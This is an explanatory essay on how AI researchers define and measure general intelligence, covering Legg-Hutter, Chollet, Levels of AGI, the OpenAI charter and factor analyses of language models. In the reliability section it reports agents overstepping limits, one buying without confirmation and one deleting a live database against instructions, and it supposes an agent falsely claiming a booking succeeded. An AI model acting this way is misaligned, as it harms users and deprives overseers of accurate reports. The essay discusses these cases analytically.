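# General Intelligence as a Measure of What AI Systems Can Do, and What It Says About Risk

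## What does it mean to call an AI system generally intelligent?

General intelligence is the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks and situations, including unfamiliar ones. An AI system with that ability, usually judged against human performance, is called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Researchers disagree over which tasks should count and how much weight each should get. For decades this disagreement mattered little in practice, because no system came close to meeting anyone's definition. That changed with language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and can then hold a conversation, write a program or answer a medical question. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia both said that AGI was here,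 though neither gave a definition or a test.

### Narrow and general systems

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves by search. It tried the legal moves from the current position, then the replies to each, then the replies to those. It scored the position at the end of each line with a formula its engineers had tuned, and played the move that led to the best score against good replies. The program could not help anyone write a letter, and even to play draughts it would have needed new rules and a new scoring formula.

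Researchers call this narrow AI. Many later narrow systems learned from data and relied less on hand-tuned formulas, but they were still limited to the tasks they were built for. *Artificial general intelligence*, an explainer from the engineering association IEEE, gives translation, protein structure prediction and game play as typical cases in which a system does well at its own task but cannot apply what it has learned elsewhere.

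A language model can draft a letter to a landlord, find the fault in a spreadsheet formula, explain a blood test, and do it all again in Portuguese. The user changes the task by typing a different request, and nobody has to rebuild the model. This range, more than brilliance at any single task, is why generality looked achieved. The turning point came in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, which could perform many language tasks without extensive further training (Mucci, Finio and Downie, *The history of AI*, 2024). In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (2026), the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan dates AGI to that model because every earlier landmark, including the Go program AlphaGo and the protein program AlphaFold, did one thing. Sloan is a little generous to GPT-3, which beat specialised models on some language tests and trailed them on others, but the argument requires only that one model could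 attempt all of them.

The range of tasks a system can do is separate from how well it does each one. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. The label "AI" makes this distinction easy to miss. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the term lumps together chess programs, protein prediction, translation software and language models as if they were one technology. A protein program's success is therefore no evidence that a chatbot is general.

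The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for diplomacy to contain. His AGI would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be able to do nearly any industrial or military job that otherwise needs a human mind. It did not have to be conscious, as long as it could replace people in jobs such as running a mine or planning a battle.

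The researchers who made the term popular did not know of Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel tells this story in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. He also objects there to the rival term "strong AI", because its opposite, "weak AI", is an odd description of the chess computer Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

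Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that people who used the term "artificial general intelligence" wanted to recover the field's original goal after years of work on single tasks. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took the term as an insult to everyone else's research, some of which, such as work on games, later helped the whole field advance. Goertzel concedes that "general" overstates what such systems can do, since any real system will handle some kinds of problems better than others. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't capture.

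### How developers make and test a language model

To make a language model, developers start with text such as web pages, books, scientific papers and program code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, of which GPT-3 had 175 billion. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable.

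The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The average penalty falls as the model trains on billions or trillions of tokens. Engineers call this stage pretraining, and the model's pretraining loss is its average penalty on text it has not seen.

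Pretraining text is full of medicine and arithmetic, though no one sets out to teach the model either. A model that has absorbed some pharmacology will be better at guessing what follows "the patient is allergic to penicillin, so the doctor prescribed", and one that can add will be better at predicting the last line of an invoice. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. People are different in this respect, since brain damage can take away someone's speech but leave their ability to do mathematics and play chess intact. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, is unpersuaded. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the entire internet first.

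A pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. So developers train it further on examples of good replies, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Some scores reflect which of two answers people prefer, and others come from tasks with checkable results. For example, the model attempts a programming problem many times, a computer runs tests on each attempt, and training makes the steps in the passing attempts more probable. Reinforcement learning therefore favours anything the scorer accepts, however the model reached it, rather than resemblance to text that people wrote, which pretraining favours.

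Developers turn a model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model writes a command, such as "search this site" or "run this file", then ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes its next command. This continues until the model finishes the job or something stops it. The surrounding software, which supplies the tools, memory and instructions, is called the harness. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this agent harness from the evaluation harness, which sets the tasks, records the attempts and grades them. According to the guide, anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the agent harness together.

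A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench Verified, an older programming benchmark, the tasks are faults that users reported in real software projects, and a repair passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking others. A model's score can depend heavily on the harness as well as the model. ARC-AGI-3, for example, places an agent in unfamiliar interactive environments, where it must work out the goal without written instructions. The AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The lower score alone would have given a poor idea of what Astra could do.

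### Ability, reliability, propensity and access

People use "capable" to mean several different things about a system, and a good deal of confusion about AI comes from mixing them up. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon for a wedding that arrives by noon on Friday and costs less than €300.

An agent's ability is the best it can do. If it even once finds a route that meets the conditions and completes the purchase, it has the ability. A failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the harness, the wording of the request or the test may be at fault. Anthropic describes how its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while working on a flight-booking problem in a benchmark. The solution was better for the customer than the benchmark's designers had foreseen, but it counted as a failure under the scoring rule.

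Reliability is how often the agent gets it right when the same kind of request comes again and again. Anthropic's guide uses two measures for this, pass@k for the chance of at least one success in k attempts and pass^k for the chance that every one of the k attempts succeeds. Take an agent that books correctly three times in four, and treat the attempts as independent:

- pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%
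- pass^3 = 0.75³, or about 42%

The gap is wider still with ten attempts, where pass@k is more than 99.9% and pass^k is less than 6%. A sales demonstration can use pass@k, but pass^k is the relevant measure for a traveller who needs all ten trips booked correctly.

An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks an agent will fail. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency by running each task several times, finding its success rate p, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all the tasks. An agent that books every kind of trip correctly three times in four scores 0.25. An agent that always succeeds on three quarters of the trips and always fails on the rest scores 1. Both succeed 75% of the time, but only the second agent's user can learn which trips to book by hand. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and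 found that recent gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Their paper dates from February 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since the summer. A success rate also counts all failures equally, whether the agent books the wrong seat or a flight to the wrong continent. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures by agents are benign and a few are catastrophic.

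Now suppose that no flight under €300 exists. The agent could stop and ask, buy a ticket for €340, or buy one that lands on Saturday. It could also report "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation, a case that Anthropic's guide uses to warn testers against taking an agent's closing message as proof. The agent is able to do all of these things, and its propensity describes which of them it tends to do.

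Real agents have made bad choices of this kind. Rabanser and colleagues cite OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a coding assistant from the company Replit, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They treat both as failures of reliability, which is fair, but a single incident isn't enough to tell whether the agent made a one-off mistake or tends to act that way. The difference affects the remedy, because trying again often fixes a one-off mistake, while an agent that tends to overspend will probably do so again.

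Access is what people have connected the agent to, and on what terms. An agent that can only display a list of flights cannot waste anyone's money, however able or careless it is, but one with a payment card can. If it also has the traveller's email account and permission to pay without approval, the same model can do much more harm or save much more time. People can give it this access by changing settings, without retraining the model.

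Regulators already make similar distinctions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, directs developers of the most advanced models to consider propensities and "affordances" as well as capabilities. Propensities include a tendency to hallucinate (to produce false statements that sound right), and affordances correspond roughly to access. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* gives a model's access to tools as an example of an affordance, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the degree of human oversight. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code adds that a risk assessment should cover the software around a model and the computing resources available while it runs, because these shape the model's effects. The categories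 do not match perfectly, since the Code treats a lack of reliability as a propensity, according to the law firm BCLP.

### Two claims about risk

People who call a system generally intelligent tend to think its broad ability settles whether it is dangerous, but they reach opposite conclusions. Some are alarmed because a system that can do nearly anything a person can do at a computer can also do harmful things and get around whoever tries to stop it, so they see generality itself as the hazard. Others are reassured because, as they see it, general AI has arrived and ordinary life has carried on, so the old fears must have been about some other, imaginary machine. Sloan leans a little towards reassurance, hoping that a plain declaration of AGI would dispel the sense of an imminent millennium and let people see AI as a deployed technology, but does not say that the technology is safe. Some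 sceptics conclude that AI poses little danger because it isn't really general. Whether ability settles the question depends on how far reliability, propensity and access can vary while ability stays the same, and whether enough ability would eventually override them, for instance by letting a system obtain access that nobody meant to give it.

The other conclusion is that general AI makes specialists in AI risk unnecessary. One argument for this starts with public access. Anybody can talk to these systems, and Sloan argues that the companies behind them have no monopoly on understanding them, since regular users have experiences that no insider has. Sloan uses this to defend everyone's right to judge whether AGI is here, but does not go further and say that nobody needs to study how such systems fail. Another argument is that if an AI system can do any intellectual work, it can analyse the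 risks of AI, and human specialists have no more claim to that job than human translators have to theirs. Both arguments depend on whether judging the danger of a system takes knowledge that people don't get from everyday use and cannot safely get by asking the system itself.

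## How have researchers defined general intelligence?

Definitions of general intelligence differ mainly in which tasks they count and whether they measure what a system can already do or how well it learns. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI a few years earlier, and Marcus Hutter proposed the most ambitious definition, which avoids choosing tasks by counting every task that a computer could set.

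### Reward across every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this precise, they used the framework of reinforcement learning. An agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins each round, and the agent earns a dollar for guessing the number of heads. The best policy with fair coins is to guess one head every time, but if the coins are biased, another guess may be better, and a good agent will notice and switch.

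Almost any game, exam or job fits this description, so there are infinitely many environments, and nobody can average over all of them equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, on the principle of Occam's razor: among explanations that fit the data, prefer the simplest. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers, and its next value is 58, but intelligence tests mark 10 as correct. Legg and Hutter want a measure that favours agents who reason this way. Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent is:

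Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that turns the history so far into a next action.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a fixed idealised computer, the reference machine, which amounts to a choice of programming language.
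- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score.

Suppose that only three environments exist, and that their complexities are made-up numbers far smaller than real ones. In the first, an agent earns reward by pressing the same lever every time. In the second, it has to alternate between two levers. The third is chess. One agent is a simple learner that repeats whatever has earned reward before, and the other is a program that can only play chess.

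| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lever | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Alternating levers | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0, or 0.325. The chess program scores 0.2/4 + 0.2/8 + 1/64, or about 0.091. Legg and Hutter likewise rank the real Deep Blue below an agent that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, ranks highest on their scale. AIXI considers every environment consistent with its history, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

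No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given job. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this and present their formula as a definition, leaving the test for later. They suggest that a tester could generate programs at random, treat each as an environment and add up an agent's weighted scores. Legg and Veness (2011) took up that project in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and warned that building a practical test was not straightforward.

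Legg and Hutter's definition leaves out how much computing an agent uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just for having a smaller brain. The definition also gives no special weight to human concerns, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

Critics have objected to the weighting. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The toy case has the same bias, since perfect chess adds less than 0.02 to the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for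 the weights.

The choice of programming language matters even more. Suppose a new language has a built-in command for chess, so that chess takes 1 bit while the lever games take 4 and 5. The learner's score falls to 0.9/16 + 0.8/32, about 0.081, and the chess program's rises to 0.2/16 + 0.2/32 + 1/2, about 0.519. The ranking reverses although neither agent has changed. Switching between any two reference machines changes complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. But each bit doubles or halves a weight, so a difference of five bits changes it by a factor of 32. Legg and Hutter knew that a new machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

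Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, how much the choice of weights can change an agent's score. They construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If this environment gets 99.9% of the total weight, AIXI, the most intelligent agent possible under the original weights, scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999. They also prove that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

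Leike and Hutter describe the machines behind such results as unnatural, so the 2007 expectation about simple machines could still be right. But nobody has a principled test of which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010 and failed. Requiring a short translation to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard machine. A Legg–Hutter score therefore always depends on the language someone chose.

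Another result in the same paper raises a different doubt: a program that only stores AIXI's moves for a long enough opening stretch can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, because later rewards hardly affect the total. The program would need an immense table of moves and would never learn anything.

### Efficiency in learning new skills

Under the definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), a table like that has skill without intelligence. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that developers can produce skill at any task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. When a person plays chess well, we can infer a broader ability, because nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it. We can't infer this about a chess program, because the intelligence involved was that of the engineers who wrote it.

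Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. In simplified form, each task in a chosen range contributes:

value of the skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks. The full formula also weights each course of training by its probability, so a system that only sometimes reaches the required skill scores lower.

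Chollet expresses the last three quantities as fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the part of that program that the system's starting state already supplies. Experience is the relevant information in each training step that the system has not yet absorbed, added up over all the steps, so a slow learner accumulates more of it. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the program would still be missing given both the starting system and the simplest program that handles the training cases perfectly. In Chollet's example, the training cases are two points on a line, with −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The rule "positive numbers are true" fits both points but fails on −0.1, which is also true. A program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would label −0.1 correctly, but it would be longer.

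Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game until both play as well as a good club player, a skill we score as 1. Both start with priors of 0.1 and face a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first system needs 10 games, an experience of 0.5. The second learns less from each game, so it needs 100 games, an experience of 1.4.

- First system: 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1.0
- Second system: 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 1.4) = 0.4

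They would perform equally well in a tournament, but on Chollet's measure the first is two and a half times as intelligent. A third system might reach the same level because its developers built in nearly all the strategy. Its priors would be 0.9, leaving a generalisation difficulty of at most 0.1. With an experience of 0.1, it would score at most 0.1 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.1.

This formula also depends on shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly. Chollet offers it as a guide to designing tests. For a fair comparison, systems need similar prior knowledge, the same range of tasks, and a fixed level of skill that all of them can reach. The most intelligent system is then the one that needed the least experience to reach that level. This work led to ARC, a set of visual puzzles with very few examples each, and the later ARC-AGI tests developed from it. ARC assumes only the kinds of knowledge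 that people seem to be born with, about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry. Language models are hard to judge by these rules because a model trained on much of the internet brings a vast, unmeasured amount of prior knowledge to each new task. We therefore can't infer much from its skill alone about how efficiently it learns.

Chollet's definition leaves out computing time, energy and the risks of learning by trial and error, though he suggests that other researchers could add them. It also doesn't count skill itself. A hospital that wants its X-rays read correctly has little reason to care how many X-rays the system studied first, and Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people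 ordinarily mean by the word.

Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet ties intelligence to human tasks, but he argues that people are specialists too. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one. They can fit shapes together in two dimensions, but they struggle in three and can't do it in four. Chollet concludes that generality is a matter of degree, is always relative to a range of tasks, and for now can be sensibly assessed only on tasks relevant to humans.

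### Levels of performance and breadth

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, proposed classifying AI systems on a grid in *Levels of AGI*. One axis grades a system's performance against people who have the relevant skill, and the other separates narrow systems from general ones.

- Emerging: about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better
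- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

A system that translates contracts is therefore compared with people who can translate. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the grid, including its examples of narrow systems. The spelling and grammar checker Grammarly is at the Expert level, Deep Blue and AlphaGo are at Virtuoso, and AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish are at Superhuman. Morris and colleagues placed the leading language models of their day at Emerging AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) recounts that Competent AGI, which no public system had reached, came closest to what most people had previously meant by "AGI".

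The levels describe what a system achieves, not how it does so. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of assumptions behind the idea of AGI, notes that Morris and colleagues allowed that later definitions might include a system's internal processes if research makes them measurable. Testers can measure a percentile if they have a list of tasks and a sample of skilled people to compare with, but the 2023 scheme included neither. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), says the field still lacks empirical grounding and proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

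The other axis of the grid is cruder because it classes systems only as narrow or general. Stockfish plays chess, while DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but the grid classes both as superhuman narrow AI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to this two-way split. They propose five levels of generality based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026). A scale like this can account for a system that is broad within medicine but useless elsewhere, or one that handles most office work but no physical work. But someone still has to decide what counts as one task. Legal work could be one task or several hundred, and the level a system reaches may depend on that choice.

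Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as one of four separate properties of an agent. The others are autonomy (how far it acts without outside direction), efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings) and the complexity of the goals it can pursue. They profile four systems, including ChatGPT-3.5 and a Waymo self-driving car. The car is much narrower, but it acts on its own in traffic at speeds that can kill someone, while ChatGPT-3.5 could only produce text. Regulators using this framework can therefore rate a system as narrow and still demand close oversight.

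### Outperforming people at paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, trace this idea to the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who wrote in 2005 that a system with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people are paid to do.

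Of all these definitions, the charter's is closest to real-world competence, meaning success at tasks as they occur in use. An accountant, for example, may have to deal with missing receipts, rules that change in March, and mistakes that cost money. Paid work includes these difficulties, which test questions usually leave out. The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" also excludes a system that succeeds only because a person checks every step.

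The same features make the definition slow to verify. A test can show in an afternoon that a model drafts good contracts, but learning whether it does a lawyer's job better than the lawyer takes much longer, because some errors surface only when a contract ends up in court. Employers' behaviour is informative but ambiguous, since the law, union agreements or the cost of reorganising may lead a firm to keep its staff even if a machine would do better work. Aguilera Briones therefore concludes that, without evidence that AI is replacing labour, we cannot determine whether current systems meet the economic definition. He also cites expert surveys that give a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116. Those forecasts are now dated, and differences in wording may explain part of the gap, but they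 suggest that experts expect a long delay between ability and replacement.

"Most" also needs a unit. Suppose AI outperforms people in jobs that employ 60% of workers but account for 40% of wages. It would qualify as AGI if "most" is measured by workers, but not by wages. If competition from AI then lowers pay in those jobs, their share of wages falls further, so the system's success moves it further from the wage threshold. The charter's wording also leaves out unpaid work, such as caring for a relative, and doesn't distinguish a system that learned a job in a week from one whose developers spent years training it.

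The people who judge whether a system is AGI may have a stake in the answer. Aguilera Briones compares a definition of AGI written by a company with such a stake to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. The definition may still be right, but the conflict of interest is a good reason to want outsiders to certify the result.

### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, think all these attempts are mistaken because they either treat human intelligence as general or promise a generality that nothing could have. They argue that people seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, but ordinary programs beat him easily, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Evolution made people good at tasks that mattered for survival and able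 to adapt quickly within that range.

Their alternative is superhuman adaptable intelligence, the ability to learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills, because a tester can time that, while a checklist of abilities never ends. They also expect specialists to outperform generalists when resources are limited. AlphaFold became so good at predicting protein structures because its developers concentrated on proteins, and a system that also had to fold laundry would probably predict them less accurately.

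Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had already answered the claim about human generality in posts on X in December 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two replied that the claim confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, even though no one does well in every possible environment. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people's time and memory are always limited, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

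Both sides rely on a standard of generality that few people need. With unlimited memory, a cheap laptop can also compute anything computable, so that sense of "general" hardly sets brains apart. Nearly all possible problems have no pattern, like memorising an endless list of random digits, and failing at them is no great defect. This also weakens Goldfeder and colleagues' appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems. Under the theorem, one system can still do well at every problem people care about, because those problems share a good deal of structure. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure.

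Speed of adaptation is useful to measure, but someone still has to choose which tasks to include and how to measure speed. The proposal covers tasks that have "utility", a term Goldfeder and colleagues leave others to define. Speed could be measured in hours, examples or computing power, and a system might be fast by one of these measures and slow by another. Measuring speed alone also rewards built-in knowledge. The third card player above, which was given most of the strategy in advance, would probably learn fastest and so rank first on this measure, although it ranks last on Chollet's.

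### Every definition depends on a choice of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, proves that whether a system counts as AGI depends on the distribution of tasks. In this framework, the claim that a system is AGI is incomplete unless it specifies a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. The proof that the distribution matters is short and mathematically almost obvious. A system that does one task well and another badly passes if the distribution contains only the first task and fails if it contains only the second.

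Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can destroy a system's status as AGI. The proof supports a weaker claim, because it requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. As with any pass mark, small changes matter mainly when a system is near the threshold. Suppose a system has to succeed on 95% of tasks and currently fails on 1%. Even if every task that changes becomes a failure, more than 4% of the mix has to change before the system drops below the threshold. A system that already fails on 4.9% can lose its status after a change of slightly more than 0.1%.

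Majumdar also shows that no computable procedure can correctly certify AGI for every possible program. Testers can still estimate one system's success rate by giving it a sample of tasks, as long as they say where the sample came from.

Every definition above involves a choice of tasks. It enters through Legg and Hutter's reference machine, the values Chollet assigns to skills, the task list that Morris and colleagues need, and the wages or headcounts used to measure OpenAI's "most". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) take their tasks from human psychology and require the cognitive range of a well-educated adult. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed on a plain performance standard, failed under *Levels of AGI*, the psychological definition and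 Chollet's, and was left undecided under the economic definition. One person did all the scoring, so the individual results are open to dispute, but they show how people can agree about what a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

| Definition | What it measures | What it leaves out | Can anyone compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Expected reward in all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones | Computing cost; any special importance of human tasks | No, only approximate it, and the ranking depends on the reference machine |
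| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | Skill gained relative to priors and experience | Skill as such; computing time, energy and risk | Not exactly; tests such as ARC stand in for it |
| *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues) | Percentile among skilled adults, for narrow or general systems | How the system works; degrees of generality | Yes, given a task list and a human sample |
| Generality levels (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Breadth of mastered tasks, in five grades | Autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, which have their own scales | Yes, once someone decides how to divide up tasks |
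| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Unpaid work; how efficiently the system learned | Only slowly, from results in actual jobs |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Speed of learning useful tasks to a superhuman level | Built-in knowledge; a definition of "useful" | For chosen tasks, but not for every task humans can do |

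## Can one number measure general intelligence?

The choice of tasks would matter less if being good at one task usually went with being good at the others. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on other kinds too. He suggested that a single hidden variable influenced all the scores and called it g, for general intelligence. Later researchers found the same pattern in many human cultures, and in dogs and orangutans. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

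### What g is

Suppose a thousand people take ten tests. A statistician puts all the scores on a common scale and finds the weighted sum that accounts for the most variation between people, called the first principal component. (Factor analysis, a closely related method, first sets aside the variation specific to each test.) If the tests were unrelated, no sum could account for much more than a tenth of the variation. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.45, the best sum accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.45) ÷ 10, or about half, which is close to what psychologists find with real tests.

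Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes this statistical regularity, "psychometric g", from "psychological g", a single capacity inside people that would explain it. Hardly anyone disputes the regularity, but psychologists disagree about whether the capacity exists. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities and that any two tests share some of them, which would produce the same correlations without any general ability. Other psychologists think the correlations arise because separate abilities help each other grow during childhood.

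A correlation also describes a particular population, so one found among people may not hold among machines. Suppose a company releases a new model every year, with one team improving its legal skills and another improving its chess. If both skills improve each year, they will correlate almost perfectly across the company's models, even though neither helped the other. Krakauer notes that real language models have this problem and others. Later models are better at nearly everything, most models learn from overlapping text, and developers know which benchmarks their models will face. Developers can therefore design models to do well on those tests, which nobody does with children.

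### Factor analyses of language models

The first studies disagreed about how many factors there were. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that the models' abilities were "not monolithic". Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and predicting text, together explained 82% of the variation. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to score higher on reasoning but lower on predicting text, so a single number would have hidden this trade-off. With so few models, though, the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly.

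Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample, 591 models from the public repository Hugging Face, with scores on 12 tests. They found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variation in scores, and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning how much the models had already learned. Their approach treats general ability as a pattern of correlations, which can exist among weak models as easily as among strong ones, so a general factor is not evidence that any model has reached human level.

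Newer data give similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, and takes this as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explains almost 70%, but two more factors are larger than chance would produce. *AGC-Bench* (2026) also finds a common factor in creative tasks, across 83 models and six domains. This factor still explains about 77% of the variation after a statistical correction for reasoning ability.

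The passage of time accounts for some of the general factor, but not all of it. Krakauer took 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks and found that the first component explained 90% of the variation, or 77% after removing the part of each score that release date predicts. Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened since laboratories began to specialise. The first component's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those from the following six months, but each group contained only seven models, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

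Krakauer's other claim, that abilities trade off once the general component is removed, needs more caution. After its removal, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the component, so what is left of each model's scores has to add up to roughly zero. With five benchmarks, this alone makes the average correlation about −0.25. The pattern of the correlations is more informative than their mostly negative sign. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

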